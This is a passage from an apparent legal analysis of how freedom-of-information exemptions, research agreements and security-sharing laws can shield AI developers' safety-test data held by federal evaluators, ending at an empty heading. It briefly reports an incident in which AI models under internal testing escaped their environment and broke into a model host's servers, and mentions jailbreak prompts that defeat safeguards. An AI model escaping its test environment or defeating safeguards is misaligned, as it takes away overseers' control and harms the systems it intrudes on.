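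The timing of the harm matters for AI records because many of them lose their commercial value when a model goes on sale. In settling a separate lawsuit, Tyson had promised not to make certain climate claims for five years unless experts supported them. Mehta held that the settlement did not affect the case, partly because an agency assesses harm when it makes its decision and cannot allow for events it could not have foreseen. If courts apply this to AI, a requester refused before a launch may do better to file again afterwards than to argue in court that the harm has passed. But an agency usually knows that a launch is coming, so a judge might expect it to have considered the date.

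### Classified information

Exemption 1, for properly classified information, is the strongest protection available for dangerous material. The information does not have to be commercial, and either the government or a company can have produced it.

An agency still has to explain the harm, but courts defer to it a good deal. In April 2026 a judge in Washington allowed the Commerce Department to withhold proposals to add foreign companies to an export-control list. According to FOIA Advisor, the department had shown that release could reveal intelligence targets and its enforcement priorities. *FOIA Court Case Update* (Heise and Huff, 2026) lists a 2025 case in which the State Department withheld the names of countries that were poor at sharing information, because publishing them could damage relations with those countries.

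In AI, the natural candidates for classification are the classified benchmark in the federal review and evaluations that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. But a developer cannot classify its own document, and classification limits who may work with the information. If officials classified the details of how a safeguard failed, engineers without security clearances might not be able to read the report they needed to fix the safeguard. Classification is therefore much better suited to the small part of a submission that would help someone build a weapon than to a whole safety report.

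### Internal deliberation

Exemption 5 protects agencies' internal papers. The part that matters most for AI testing is the deliberative-process privilege, which protects advice and discussion that come before an agency's decision, so that officials can speak frankly. The privilege lasts 25 years and usually does not cover facts that an agency can separate from the advice.

In a typical example from Katsas, asylum officers interview applicants and recommend to a supervisor whether to grant asylum. The immigration agency released the factual parts of these recommendations and withheld the officers' analysis. The court allowed this because releasing the analysis would make officers less candid and help dishonest applicants invent better stories. In *Greenspan*, NHTSA could likewise withhold staff discussions about whether and how to investigate Tesla.

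Agencies lose when they use stock phrases to justify withholding records. In February 2026, a judge ordered NHTSA to release many records about its proposed guidelines on distracted driving. The agency had made generic claims about six broad categories of records, and the judge saw no point in giving it another chance to explain, according to FOIA Advisor.

A developer's own submission usually falls outside Exemption 5, because the developer is not an agency. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit made an exception for papers that the Justice Department had exchanged with private parties about related lawsuits, because the department and those parties had agreed that they shared a common interest. Heise and Huff point out that another appeals court had refused to apply the common-interest idea to a request for help from a foreign government. The exception would be hard to extend to a developer and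 the officials testing its model, who are not fighting a lawsuit together and may want different findings.

### Law-enforcement records

Three of the six harms that Exemption 7 lists for law-enforcement records are relevant to AI: interfering with enforcement proceedings (7(A)), revealing investigative techniques in a way that could help people break the law (7(E)), and endangering someone's life or physical safety (7(F)).

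CAISI tests models by agreement and has no power to punish anyone, so its ordinary evaluations would be hard to describe as law-enforcement records. An incident report that a developer sends to the FBI after someone steals model weights is different. Investigators could withhold details that might warn the thief, but they would need to identify the investigation and explain the danger. In March 2026 a judge rejected the tax agency's claims under 7(A) and 7(E) because the agency had done neither. A 7(A) claim also weakens with time. Heise and Huff describe a 2025 ruling in which the court rejected the argument that disclosure could interfere with a possible retrial, because the case was 30 years old and the government had already revealed its evidence.

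Courts have begun to consider Exemption 7(E) for documents about AI. On 14 October 2026 a judge partly upheld the tax agency's refusal to release information from the "data cards" for its AI models, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. The case is of limited help to a developer whose model CAISI has tested, because the tax agency investigates tax crimes and the records concerned its own models. Courts also differ over how much risk an agency must show. FOIA Advisor reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington declined to follow the Eighth Circuit, which requires an actual expectation of harm.

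### When release would be a crime

FOIA's exemptions only allow officials to withhold a company's information, but the Trade Secrets Act often requires them to. The Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose trade secrets and similar confidential business information without legal authority. An official who does so can face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

The Act adds less protection than its penalties suggest. If no exemption covers a record, FOIA requires the agency to release it, which gives the official legal authority to disclose it. The Act therefore matters mainly when Exemption 4 covers the information but an official wants to publish it anyway. It stops CAISI, for instance, from choosing to post a developer's secret training method on its website.

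A company cannot sue directly under the Act, but it can bring a reverse-FOIA suit arguing that a release would be unlawful. Sunoco Pipeline did this over modelling data it had given to the Transportation Department. In September 2023, a court allowed the case to proceed, finding that the company had adequately alleged that the Act was breached and that its data were commercial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT*.

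An agency might also argue that the Act exempts it from the foreseeable-harm rule, which does not apply where another law prohibits release. That argument is circular, because the Act prohibits only releases that the law does not authorise, and the dispute is about whether FOIA authorises this one. The judges in the Tyson, Tesla and TVA cases all considered harm before deciding whether the agency could withhold commercial information.

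### The sample submission, item by item

The table gives the best existing ground for withholding each item and the point at which it is most likely to fail.

| Item | Best existing ground | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Access to a model with safeguards reduced | Exemption 4 for weights; Exemption 1 for classified tests | Prompts and notes that the testers wrote |
| (b) Description of the safeguards | Exemption 4 | General claims, and details the company has published |
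| (c) The developer's dangerous-capability test results | Exemption 4 | Results that no longer help competitors; hazardous text |
| (d) Incident report | Exemption 4; Exemption 7 if investigators compile it | Facts that only embarrass the company |
| (e) List of customers proposed for early access | Exemption 4 | Customers already announced, and names officials added |
| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | Exemption 4 for company data; Exemption 5 for advice | Findings of fact that the government made |

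If the government holds a copy of the weights under item (a), the weights are clearly a trade secret. Saved transcripts are harder to classify, because the testers wrote the prompts and the developer's model produced the answers on government instructions. An agency could argue that the answers reveal how a confidential product works, and this argument would probably succeed for an unreleased model. After launch, anyone can put similar questions to the public version, but the transcripts may still be protected. In the *Washington Post* case, Tesla could keep its combined data confidential even though drivers could see individual data points on their phones or screens. A model with its safeguards removed also behaves differently from the one on sale.

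The technical parts of item (b) should be the easiest to protect. The developer can explain how a competitor would copy the design, and it will normally have kept the details within a small team. It should make this case separately for each part of the document, because releasing a general account of the safeguards may not harm its business.

Item (c) depends more on timing. An unreleased model's scores should qualify, but an agency may struggle to find commercial harm in scores for a model that has been on sale for a year. The developer's testing methods could stay valuable longer. In the TVA case, an insurer's prices still revealed how it judged risk after the policy had expired, so the court allowed TVA to keep them secret.

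An incident report often mixes details that would help a competitor with facts that would only damage the company's reputation. Mehta declined to decide whether harm to Tyson's reputation counted, because harm from competition was enough. A developer should therefore not rely on harm to its reputation for item (d). If the report describes an unfixed flaw, the developer can say that thieves would use it to steal valuable technology, which is a commercial harm. The federal exemptions do not protect the copy that California holds.

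Courts have long treated customer lists as commercial, so there is a strong case for withholding item (e) until the names are public. The Sixth Circuit held that TVA could not use Exemption 4 to withhold the names of companies that an industry group listed on its website, but could withhold the names of companies that had considered joining and never did. By the same reasoning, an agency could release the names of customers that a developer has announced and withhold the names of those the developer proposed but did not choose.

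### The evaluator's own report

Item (f) is the hardest case because Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtained from a person, and "person" does not include a federal agency. The Department of Justice's older *OIP Guidance* explains that the exemption cannot protect information generated inside an agency, even if it is extremely valuable and was expensive to produce.

According to Department of Justice training slides (2023), a company's information does not lose the exemption just because an agency summarizes or reformulates it, for example in an inspection or audit. Larsen notes that two appeals courts have taken this view, though a trial court has suggested that information might lose protection once an agency has "substantially reformulated" it. In a separate dispute over TVA's contracts with a gas pipeline company, the exemption applied because TVA had not turned the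 company's information into its own analysis, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

Exemption 4 should still cover a passage in CAISI's report that repeats the developer's description of a safeguard, or a table that rearranges the developer's test scores. The exemption can also protect the government's own words if they would reveal the company's information. In the TVA case, TVA may have written the comments on the law firm's drafts. The Sixth Circuit let it withhold them because a reader could probably work out from them what the drafts contained.

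The existing cases do not settle whether new test results count as information supplied by the developer. Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model can help plan an attack on a power grid, and the developer had never tested for this. The developer could argue that the finding reveals a property of its confidential product, much as a factory inspection reveals facts about the factory. A requester could reply that the developer never supplied the finding and could not have, because it did not know about it. The requester's argument seems stronger when the report gives only a general conclusion, and the developer's seems stronger when the result exposes how the model or its safeguards work.

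As a result, a weakness that the developer found and reported has a stronger claim to protection than one that only the government found, even if an attacker could do equal damage with either. A prompt that CAISI's staff wrote to defeat the safeguards may be the most dangerous line in the report, but it came from the government, not the developer. The best argument for withholding it under Exemption 4 is that it exposes the design of the safeguard it defeats. That argument will be hard to make if nobody understands why the prompt works.

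Exemption 5 could protect evaluators' recommendations and their debates over what the results mean, but only if these were meant to inform a decision. Staff advice to the NSA director on whether a model is a "covered frontier model" fits well. The exemption is a poor fit for a finished CAISI evaluation that nobody will use to make a particular decision, since CAISI does not license models. The scores are facts, which the agency would normally have to separate and release. CAISI could also weaken its claim by sending the draft to the developer for comment, because the document would then have left the government.

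Another privilege under Exemption 5 covers some commercial information the government itself generates. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), mainly to protect the government while it is awarding contracts. TVA claimed this privilege for more than two years in the Sixth Circuit case and then dropped it. The privilege would be a weak basis for withholding a safety evaluation, since CAISI is not trying to sell the results or get a better price.

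### The gaps that remain

The most serious gap concerns information that is dangerous to the public but has little commercial value. Exemption 4 protects businesses, so a transcript does not meet its harm test merely by explaining how to make a pathogen. Exemption 1 applies only if officials classify the text. Exemption 7(F) protects people's lives and safety, but it covers only law-enforcement records. Agencies used Exemption 2 to withhold other security-sensitive material until the Supreme Court limited the exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores.

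An agency can often avoid this gap by classifying a dangerous passage, but it needs people with the authority to classify and the expertise to recognise the danger in time. Classification is also a poor solution for a weakness that many companies need to fix. A single release could do great harm, though the gap is probably narrow. It covers only hazardous content and working attack methods that officials have left unclassified and cannot tie to a company's confidential data.

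The existing exemptions leave a wider gap for findings the government produces itself, though much of that information ought to be public. Current law separates information mainly by who produced it, but whether someone could use it to cause harm is often a better test. An Exemption 3 statute could apply that test instead, and a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) might protect some jointly produced results.

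Developers also face uncertainty that no contract can remove. A promise of confidentiality is useful evidence, but the agency and then a judge will decide whether the exemption applies, perhaps years later and using evidence the developer must supply. Sheffner explains that an agency also cannot use the exemptions to withhold information from either chamber of Congress or its committees, so even a developer's most sensitive test results could still reach a congressional hearing.

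## Choosing how to hand the data over

The same document can have strong or weak protection depending on how the developer hands it over. If a developer gives CAISI a description of safeguards under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the agency must rely on Exemption 4 and show that release would do harm. Some other federal laws forbid the release of information that companies share in particular ways, and FOIA's Exemption 3 recognises these laws. An agency relying on one of them only has to show that the information fits the statute.

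Congress wrote none of these statutes for AI testing, so each covers only some of a developer's data. The table compares the seven main routes. A developer can use several at once, and usually should when the package contains different kinds of data.

| Route | Legal basis | What it protects | How long | What the developer must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement with confidentiality terms | Exemption 4 | Confidential business information | While it stays private and release would do harm | Keep it private; get a written promise | A contract cannot create an exemption |
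| CRADA | 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) | The developer's confidential business information; some research results | Developer's data: no limit. Results: up to 5 years, rarely 30 | Sign before sharing; ask for results to be covered | The work is not research, or the information is not commercial |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | 6 U.S.C. 1501–1510 | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | No limit, if shared while the Act is in force | Share for a cybersecurity purpose, normally through Homeland Security | The Act lapses, or there is no cyber threat |
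| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | 6 U.S.C. 673 | Information about the security of critical infrastructure | No fixed limit | Submit it voluntarily, with the required statement | It goes to the wrong agency or supports a licensing decision |
| Defense Production Act | 50 U.S.C. 4555(d) | Information the government demands under the Act | Until the president decides that secrecy harms national defence | Ask for confidential treatment | The government did not use the Act |
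| Classification | Exemption 1 | National-security information | Normally up to 25 years | Ask an official to classify it | Officials decline, or classify too late |
| Inspection on the developer's systems | None: FOIA covers only agency records | Whatever the agency never copies | While the agency has no copy | Control copying and downloads | Testers' notes and saved outputs are agency records |

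### Plain agreements, and what CAISI uses

A plain agreement is the easiest route to set up, because it can cover any document and needs no special legal status. It should describe the information it covers, promise confidentiality and require the agency to consult the developer before any release. These terms give the developer good evidence that Exemption 4 applies, but they don't help protect findings that the government's testers make on their own.

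The legal form of CAISI's agreements is not public. When NIST announced the latest three in May 2026, it called them "agreements" and "collaborations" but did not say what kind of contract they were. It also mentioned "targeted research", which would fit a CRADA but could also describe work under a plain agreement. The legal basis of the federal review is also unclear. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit over the unpublished framework, alleges that the government has never specified the framework's statutory basis.

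The U.S. Code requires each agency to keep a record of the CRADAs it signs, so outsiders could try to find out whether CAISI's agreements are CRADAs by asking the Commerce Department if they are in its record.

### Research agreements

In a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party work together on a specified research or development project that fits the laboratory's mission. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and other resources, but it cannot pay the outside party. The legal definition of a laboratory is broad enough that CAISI, as part of NIST, could probably sign a CRADA.

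A requester might object that checking a finished model before launch is inspection, not research. The developer would have a better answer if the agreement set out research questions, such as how to measure a model's skill at finding software flaws, rather than just promising a test.

The law forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from its partner in this work. The ban has no end date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists cases from 1996 and 2002 in which courts accepted the ban as a ground for withholding.

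A CRADA uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential information, so it cannot protect facts that are not commercial, but it spares the agency from having to foresee harm. If someone requested a model's test scores a year after launch, CAISI would have to explain under a plain agreement how releasing them could still hurt the developer's business, whereas under a CRADA it could withhold them for as long as the developer kept them private. Developers will like this, but it also lets an agency hide information that no longer needs protection.

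A separate clause lets the laboratory's director protect the results of the research for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. This could close the gap that Exemption 4 leaves for the government's own findings. For example, if CAISI discovers that a certain kind of prompt defeats a developer's filter, the director could protect that finding as though the developer had reported it.

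Since 2021 the agency has been able to extend this period to 30 years in total, but only if the information could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization". Nuclear technology is an example given in the law. A safety finding would rarely qualify, because nobody is trying to turn it into a product.

The director does not have to protect results, so a developer should get the terms in writing before testing starts. CAISI should resist protecting all results for five years, because the public pays for its work and most test scores stop being sensitive at launch. A fairer clause would protect only named kinds of results, such as working attack prompts, until the developer fixes the flaw, and would let CAISI publish its conclusions. The clause would still not cover instructions for making a pathogen, because they are not commercial information, no matter who writes them.

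### Cyber threat reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower class of information, which it calls cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code defines indicators to include security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused, including a description of stolen data. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to an information system.

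A report that someone stole model weights through a flaw in a company's network would fit well. So would technical details of a July 2026 attack that Protect Democracy describes in its complaint. In that attack, AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Jailbreaks are harder to fit within the Act. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon defeats a kind of control, but it does not threaten a computer system. The U.S. Code (2024) also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files is much more likely to qualify. Scores on biology tests probably fall outside the Act.

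The U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold qualifying information "without discretion", whether or not it is commercial. A developer that also wants the government to treat the information as proprietary has to label it that way. The Act also overrides state public-records laws, so it could protect the technical details of an attack in California's copy of an incident report, in addition to any protection under California law. It is less certain that a report California requires would count as sharing under the Act.

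The Act also limits governments to using the information for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing a specific threat of death, and generally bars them from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities. These limits might tempt a developer to describe an embarrassing safety failure as a cyber threat. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section, however, preserves duties to report under other laws, along with protections for whistleblowers.

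The 2015 Act is not on the Justice Department's list of July 2026. That proves little, because the list omits statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected. The Act cites Exemption 3 directly, which should help, and the government has begun to invoke the Act in court.

The developer's legal protection also depends on where it sends the information. The Act makes a process run by the Department of Homeland Security the standard channel. Sharing directly with CAISI should still qualify for the FOIA exemption, since the U.S. Code lists the Commerce Department as one of seven "appropriate Federal entities". Under the U.S. Code, however, the Act's protection against lawsuits applies only if the company uses the Homeland Security process or a listed exception. One exception allows follow-up conversations about a threat the company has already reported, so the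 safest course is to report to Homeland Security first and then discuss the details with CAISI.

The drawback is that the government must quickly share the information with all seven entities, including the Defense, Energy and Justice Departments. FOIA requesters cannot get it, but many more officials and computer systems will hold copies, any of which hackers could steal. Details of an unfixed flaw in the systems that guard model weights may be safer on the developer's own servers.

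### How the 2015 Act lapsed

The 2015 Act is temporary, and Congress has let it lapse twice. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. A spending law of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025). After another brief lapse, President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as described in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

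In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), but a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill had failed in July. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as a roadblock to a long renewal because he wants to address free-speech concerns.

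On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Either the funding measure or the defence bill could include an extension, but Thune was still negotiating the text.

Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected afterwards, as Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out during the first lapse. A developer that reported a flaw on 10 December would therefore keep the Act's protection, but if it waited until a lapse began, it would have to rely on Exemption 4 and hope that Congress filled the gap retroactively.

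Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. This uncertainty also affects GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026 under the June executive order. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official as acknowledging that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". A developer should check the Act's status on the day it shares anything and cover the same information with a confidentiality agreement as a fallback.

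### Critical infrastructure and other statutes

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is permanent. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024), it exempts from release both information about the security of critical infrastructure and the identity of the company that submitted it. The company must submit the information voluntarily to a covered agency, with an express statement claiming protection. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI), a part of Homeland Security, receives, checks and marks these submissions.

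Security tests and risk evaluations can qualify under the U.S. Code only if they concern critical infrastructure or the systems that protect it. If a developer found that its model could exploit a flaw in the software that runs power stations, a report on that flaw would qualify, but a report on the model's own safeguards probably would not. A report sent only to CAISI would probably not qualify either, because CAISI is the wrong agency.

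Developers could also lose this protection if their sharing does not count as voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, information is not voluntarily shared if officials rely on it to decide on a licence or permit. The June order states that the federal review is not a licensing scheme, but critics say it has become one in practice. If a court agreed with them, whatever a developer submitted for the review might no longer be protected.

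A 2022 law, CIRCIA, covers reports to CISA about cyber incidents. The U.S. Code exempts these reports, whether compulsory or voluntary, from FOIA under Exemption 3. The rule that will make reporting compulsory was under White House review in autumn 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It will give larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, 72 hours to report a serious incident. CIRCIA is better suited than the 2015 Act to a full account of stolen weights, because its exemption covers the whole report and not just the threat indicators in it.

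Several statutes on the Justice Department's list protect records based on which agency holds them or why the company supplied them. One covers information about the NSA's functions, so it may protect parts of the NSA's decision on whether a model belongs in the federal review. Another covers applications for export licences, which could matter if the Commerce Department restricts a model again. Companies' proposals for government contracts are also protected, unless the final contract incorporates them.

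One NIST statute protects information from release if the director finds that disclosure might endanger the public. This public-safety test is the one most needed for dangerous AI data, but the statute covers only information from investigations of building failures.

### When the government demands or classifies the data

The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act applies when the government uses its power under the Act to obtain information, as BIS did in its compulsory survey of January 2024. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish what it supplied unless the president determines that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule commits a crime.

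A developer cannot choose this route for itself, and citing the Act in the covering letter does not make a voluntary submission to CAISI confidential. The Justice Department's list also does not include the clause, though it includes a different clause of the Act, on reviews of foreign investment. Congress has long enacted most of the Act for limited periods, so a company that receives a demand should check that the relevant section is in force.

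The government also controls classification. A developer can ask for it and can agree in advance that testers will record dangerous results only on classified systems. It should also ask for a named official with the authority to classify, who can review those results before they are shared. An official has to decide that particular information meets the standard for classification, even if the testing took place in a classified room. Documents related to a classified document are not automatically classified either. For example, the federal review relies on a classified benchmark, but the White House has acknowledged that the framework describing the review is unclassified.

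### Letting officials look without taking a copy

The surest way to protect a file from release under FOIA is not to give it to an agency. Testers can instead query a model on the developer's servers and read sensitive design documents on a company computer that blocks downloads. Keeping files on the developer's systems works particularly well for model weights, because testers rarely need a copy of them to learn what a model can do.

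Inspection protects only the material that stays with the developer, not the testers' notes, screenshots and saved answers. Storing CAISI's notes on the developer's servers would not solve this, because the notes would probably still be agency records, held on CAISI's behalf. An agreement that testers will write nothing down would be improper, because federal officials have a legal duty to document their decisions.

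Relying on inspection for everything would make the testing worse. Testers who cannot keep the evidence may be unable to repeat a test or defend a finding that the developer disputes. The developer could also lose or alter its logs.

As a reasonable compromise, the developer could promise to keep the logs for several years while CAISI keeps a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files. CAISI should always hold its own record of what it tested, how, and with what result. Otherwise the public could not check the government's work, even after the commercial reasons for secrecy had passed.

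### Preparing the package

The developer should divide the submission into a main document and separate annexes. The main document can describe the model, the tests and the safeguards in general terms, while the annexes hold the technical design, the unfixed flaws and any hazardous answers. The developer can then send each annex through the channel that suits it, and the agency can release the main document without editing it line by line. A single report that mixes everything is harder to protect. The 2015 Act, for example, covers the threat indicators in a report but not the surrounding text.

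Each sensitive passage needs a mark that tells a FOIA officer what it is, why it is confidential and when that will end. For example:

> Annex B2 contains filter thresholds. They are confidential commercial information supplied under our CRADA. Releasing them would let a competitor copy the filter. Their confidentiality should be reviewed when we retire this design.

Marking every page "confidential" weakens the company's claim to confidentiality. A mark is useful as evidence that the company treats a passage as private, and it loses that value if it also appears on text copied from the company's website. Blanket marks also leave FOIA staff, who may know little about AI, to guess which passages are dangerous to release. If the dispute reaches court, someone will have to defend each mark with evidence, and a judge who finds several baseless has reason to doubt the rest.

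A public summary gives the agency something to release at once, and writing it makes the developer decide what it can safely disclose. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that explained why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Both came out within roughly six weeks of the incident, which shows that a detailed public account can follow soon after even a serious failure. The developer should check the summary against the annexes, because it can hardly claim that a detail is private after publishing it.

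The developer should also limit who receives each annex. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through an expert group, the TRAINS Taskforce, but they may not have seen the original agreement. The contract should name the offices allowed to receive the annexes, require notice before anyone passes them on, and require that the marks stay on every copy. Legal commentary on Mondaq advises developers to find out who will receive their material before they join the federal review.

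Companies often ask the recipient to return or destroy documents afterwards. A federal agency can agree to this only as far as federal records law allows, and it cannot destroy a document to avoid a freedom-of-information request that someone has already made.

### Routes for the sample submission

The table assumes that CAISI is willing to sign a CRADA and that the 2015 Act is still in force.

| Item | Main route | Terms to add |
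|---|---|---|
| (a) Access to a model with safeguards reduced | Inspection on the developer's servers | No transfer of weights; CRADA for saved transcripts; classified systems for weapons tests |
| (b) Description of the safeguards | CRADA for the written description; inspection for the most sensitive details | General account in a public summary; 2015 Act for flaws that threaten computer systems |
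| (c) The developer's dangerous-capability test results | CRADA | Scores marked for release at launch; hazardous answers kept on the developer's servers or classified |
| (d) Incident report | Report to CISA under the 2022 law for a cyber incident; CRADA or plain agreement for any other | Public account after the fix; separate check of California's rules for the state's copy |
| (e) List of customers proposed for early access | Plain agreement | Marks that end at general sale |
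| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | CRADA clause on results, for sensitive findings only | Conclusions free for release; attack prompts protected until the fix; classification for weapons details |

Item (e) gets a plain agreement because choosing customers is not research, so a court might not accept that the government obtained the list through a CRADA project. Exemption 4 should be enough to protect the list.

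If CAISI will not sign a CRADA, a plain agreement can protect items (b) and (c) almost as well, as long as the developer can explain how release would hurt its business. Item (f) would lose more protection, because Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own findings. In that case, the developer should test thoroughly and report weaknesses before CAISI does. CAISI should put any prompt that still works in a separate annex and ask for a classification review before it shares the report.

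## Handling a request for the records

A request for the records tests the developer's markings and agreements. The agency must answer the requester by a fixed date, and it usually must warn the developer before releasing anything confidential. Either the requester or the developer can sue the agency, and who has to prove what depends on which of them sues.

| Stage | Deadline | Who must justify their position |
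|---|---|---|
| Decision on whether to speed up the request | 10 calendar days | The requester, who must show a compelling need |
| Company's objection | Set by the agency, often a matter of days | The company |
| Agency's decision | 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances | The agency, which must give reasons for withholding |
| Requester's appeal within the agency | At least 90 days to file; 20 working days for the agency to decide | The agency |
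| Requester's lawsuit | Six years to sue; 30 days for the agency to respond | The agency, before a judge who decides afresh |
| Company's lawsuit to stop a release | Before the release date the agency has announced | The company, before a judge who mostly reviews the agency's reasoning |

### The agency's first decisions

A requester can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit over the unpublished framework for the federal review, sets out the usual test. The requester's main activity must be informing the public, and the public must urgently need information about something the government is doing. A journalist asking about tests of a model due out next month could probably pass, but a rival developer could not, because informing the public is not its main activity.

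To meet the 20-day deadline, an agency must gather and review the documents, then tell the requester what it will release or withhold, why, and how to appeal. Acknowledging the request is not enough, under a 2013 D.C. Circuit ruling that the brief cites. The records should follow within days or a few weeks. Agencies miss such dates even when a judge is overseeing the case. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that a *Washington Post* team examined 339 active FOIA lawsuits and found 26 in which agencies said staff shortages kept them from meeting their deadlines for producing records.

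An agency that withholds test results for an unannounced model still confirms that it tested the model. According to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026), an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if acknowledging them would harm an interest that an exemption protects. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA would not discuss in the 1970s. CAISI could use it for an unannounced model, but it would look absurd once the developer had advertised the government's tests.

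### Warning the company

Executive Order 12600 (1987) requires agencies to have procedures for warning a company before releasing its confidential business information. The agency sends this warning, called submitter notice, after it has reviewed the records and concluded that it may have to release them. The requirement covers information that the company marked as confidential, as well as unmarked information if the agency has reason to expect that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Marking records is therefore useful even if a judge would later give the marks little weight, because a FOIA officer can see from them which company to notify.

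The order does not require notice if the agency has already decided to withhold the information, if the information is already public, or if another law requires its release. A developer may therefore never hear about a request that the agency refused. The request logs that many agencies publish are worth checking, since a refused requester may appeal or sue.

The order covers only records that a company provided, so CAISI might not think to send notice before releasing its own report, item (f) in the sample submission. That report contains the developer's test scores, which a FOIA officer unfamiliar with the file might not recognise. The developer should ask for a clause in its agreement that requires notice for any record describing its model, whoever wrote it.

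The order only requires agencies to give a company a reasonable period to object. The Commerce Department, whose rules cover CAISI, has given companies seven working days, with extensions for good cause. The agency's FOIA deadline for responding to the requester keeps running during that period. Seven working days is very little time to find the engineer who knows why a threshold is sensitive, so a developer should write most of its explanation when it submits the data.

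A good objection identifies particular passages, gives evidence that the company keeps them private, and explains what a competitor could do with them. An objection to the release of part of item (b) might read:

> We object to the release of pages 3 to 7 of Annex B2, which give the scores at which our filter blocks a request. Eleven employees can open this file, and we have never published its contents. CAISI promised confidentiality in our agreement of 3 March. A competitor could use these scores to copy a filter that took us fourteen months to adjust. We do not object to the release of pages 1, 2 and 8.

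A sworn statement from someone who manages the file would strengthen the developer's case for withholding it. Agreeing to release what doesn't need protection also helps, because it gives officials more reason to trust the company. The developer should raise every exemption that might apply, including any statute under which it shared the data. It should also point out dangerous content that has no commercial value, so that officials can consider classifying it.

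If the agency rejects the objection and decides to release the information, the order requires it to explain why in writing and to give the company a release date. The company generally cannot appeal within the agency, so it has until that date to go to court.

### When the requester sues

A requester who is refused can appeal to a more senior official, and normally has to do so before suing. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first.

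The agency starts at a disadvantage in court. In a case about a request to the Justice Department, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the standard rules: the judge reviews the decision afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly, and expects the agency to justify everything it withheld. The requester is also at a disadvantage because it cannot see the disputed documents.

The Vaughn index is meant to reduce that handicap. It lists each withheld record or passage with a description, the exemption claimed and the reason. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit objected to agencies making sweeping claims that nobody could check. Agencies do not have to supply an index when they first refuse a request, though many requesters ask for one. In court, the agency usually supports the index with sworn statements from officials.

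Judges can set how quickly an agency must process records. In a lawsuit for records about the possible deployment of federal agents at polling places, the government first said it had found no relevant records, then reversed itself (Law & Crime, 2026). Judge Beryl Howell ordered two immigration agencies to process at least 1,000 pages a month, and later ordered a partial index by 10 September 2026.

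An index entry for an AI record needs enough detail to justify withholding the record without revealing the secret. "Technical document, 12 pages, Exemption 4" gives the judge no basis for assessing the claim. "List of prompts that still defeat the filter in a model on sale" justifies the withholding, but it also reveals to everyone that such prompts exist. The agency can put the more revealing explanation in a statement that only the judge reads.

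FOIA also lets the judge read the withheld records in private. Judges do this when the index is too vague, when they doubt the agency's good faith, or when there are few pages to read. They are more reluctant with classified records and tend to defer to officials about how dangerous release would be. Private review would suit a short safety report better than thousands of transcripts, which a judge could not evaluate without technical help.

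The company is not automatically a party to the requester's lawsuit. Executive Order 12600 tells agencies to notify the company promptly when someone sues for its confidential information, and the company can then ask to join. It usually should, because the agency cannot prove from its own files how the company treats a document, and the agency may stop defending the case. In *Argus Leader*, the Agriculture Department decided not to appeal after losing at trial, and the grocers' trade association itself took the case to the Supreme Court.

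### When the company sues

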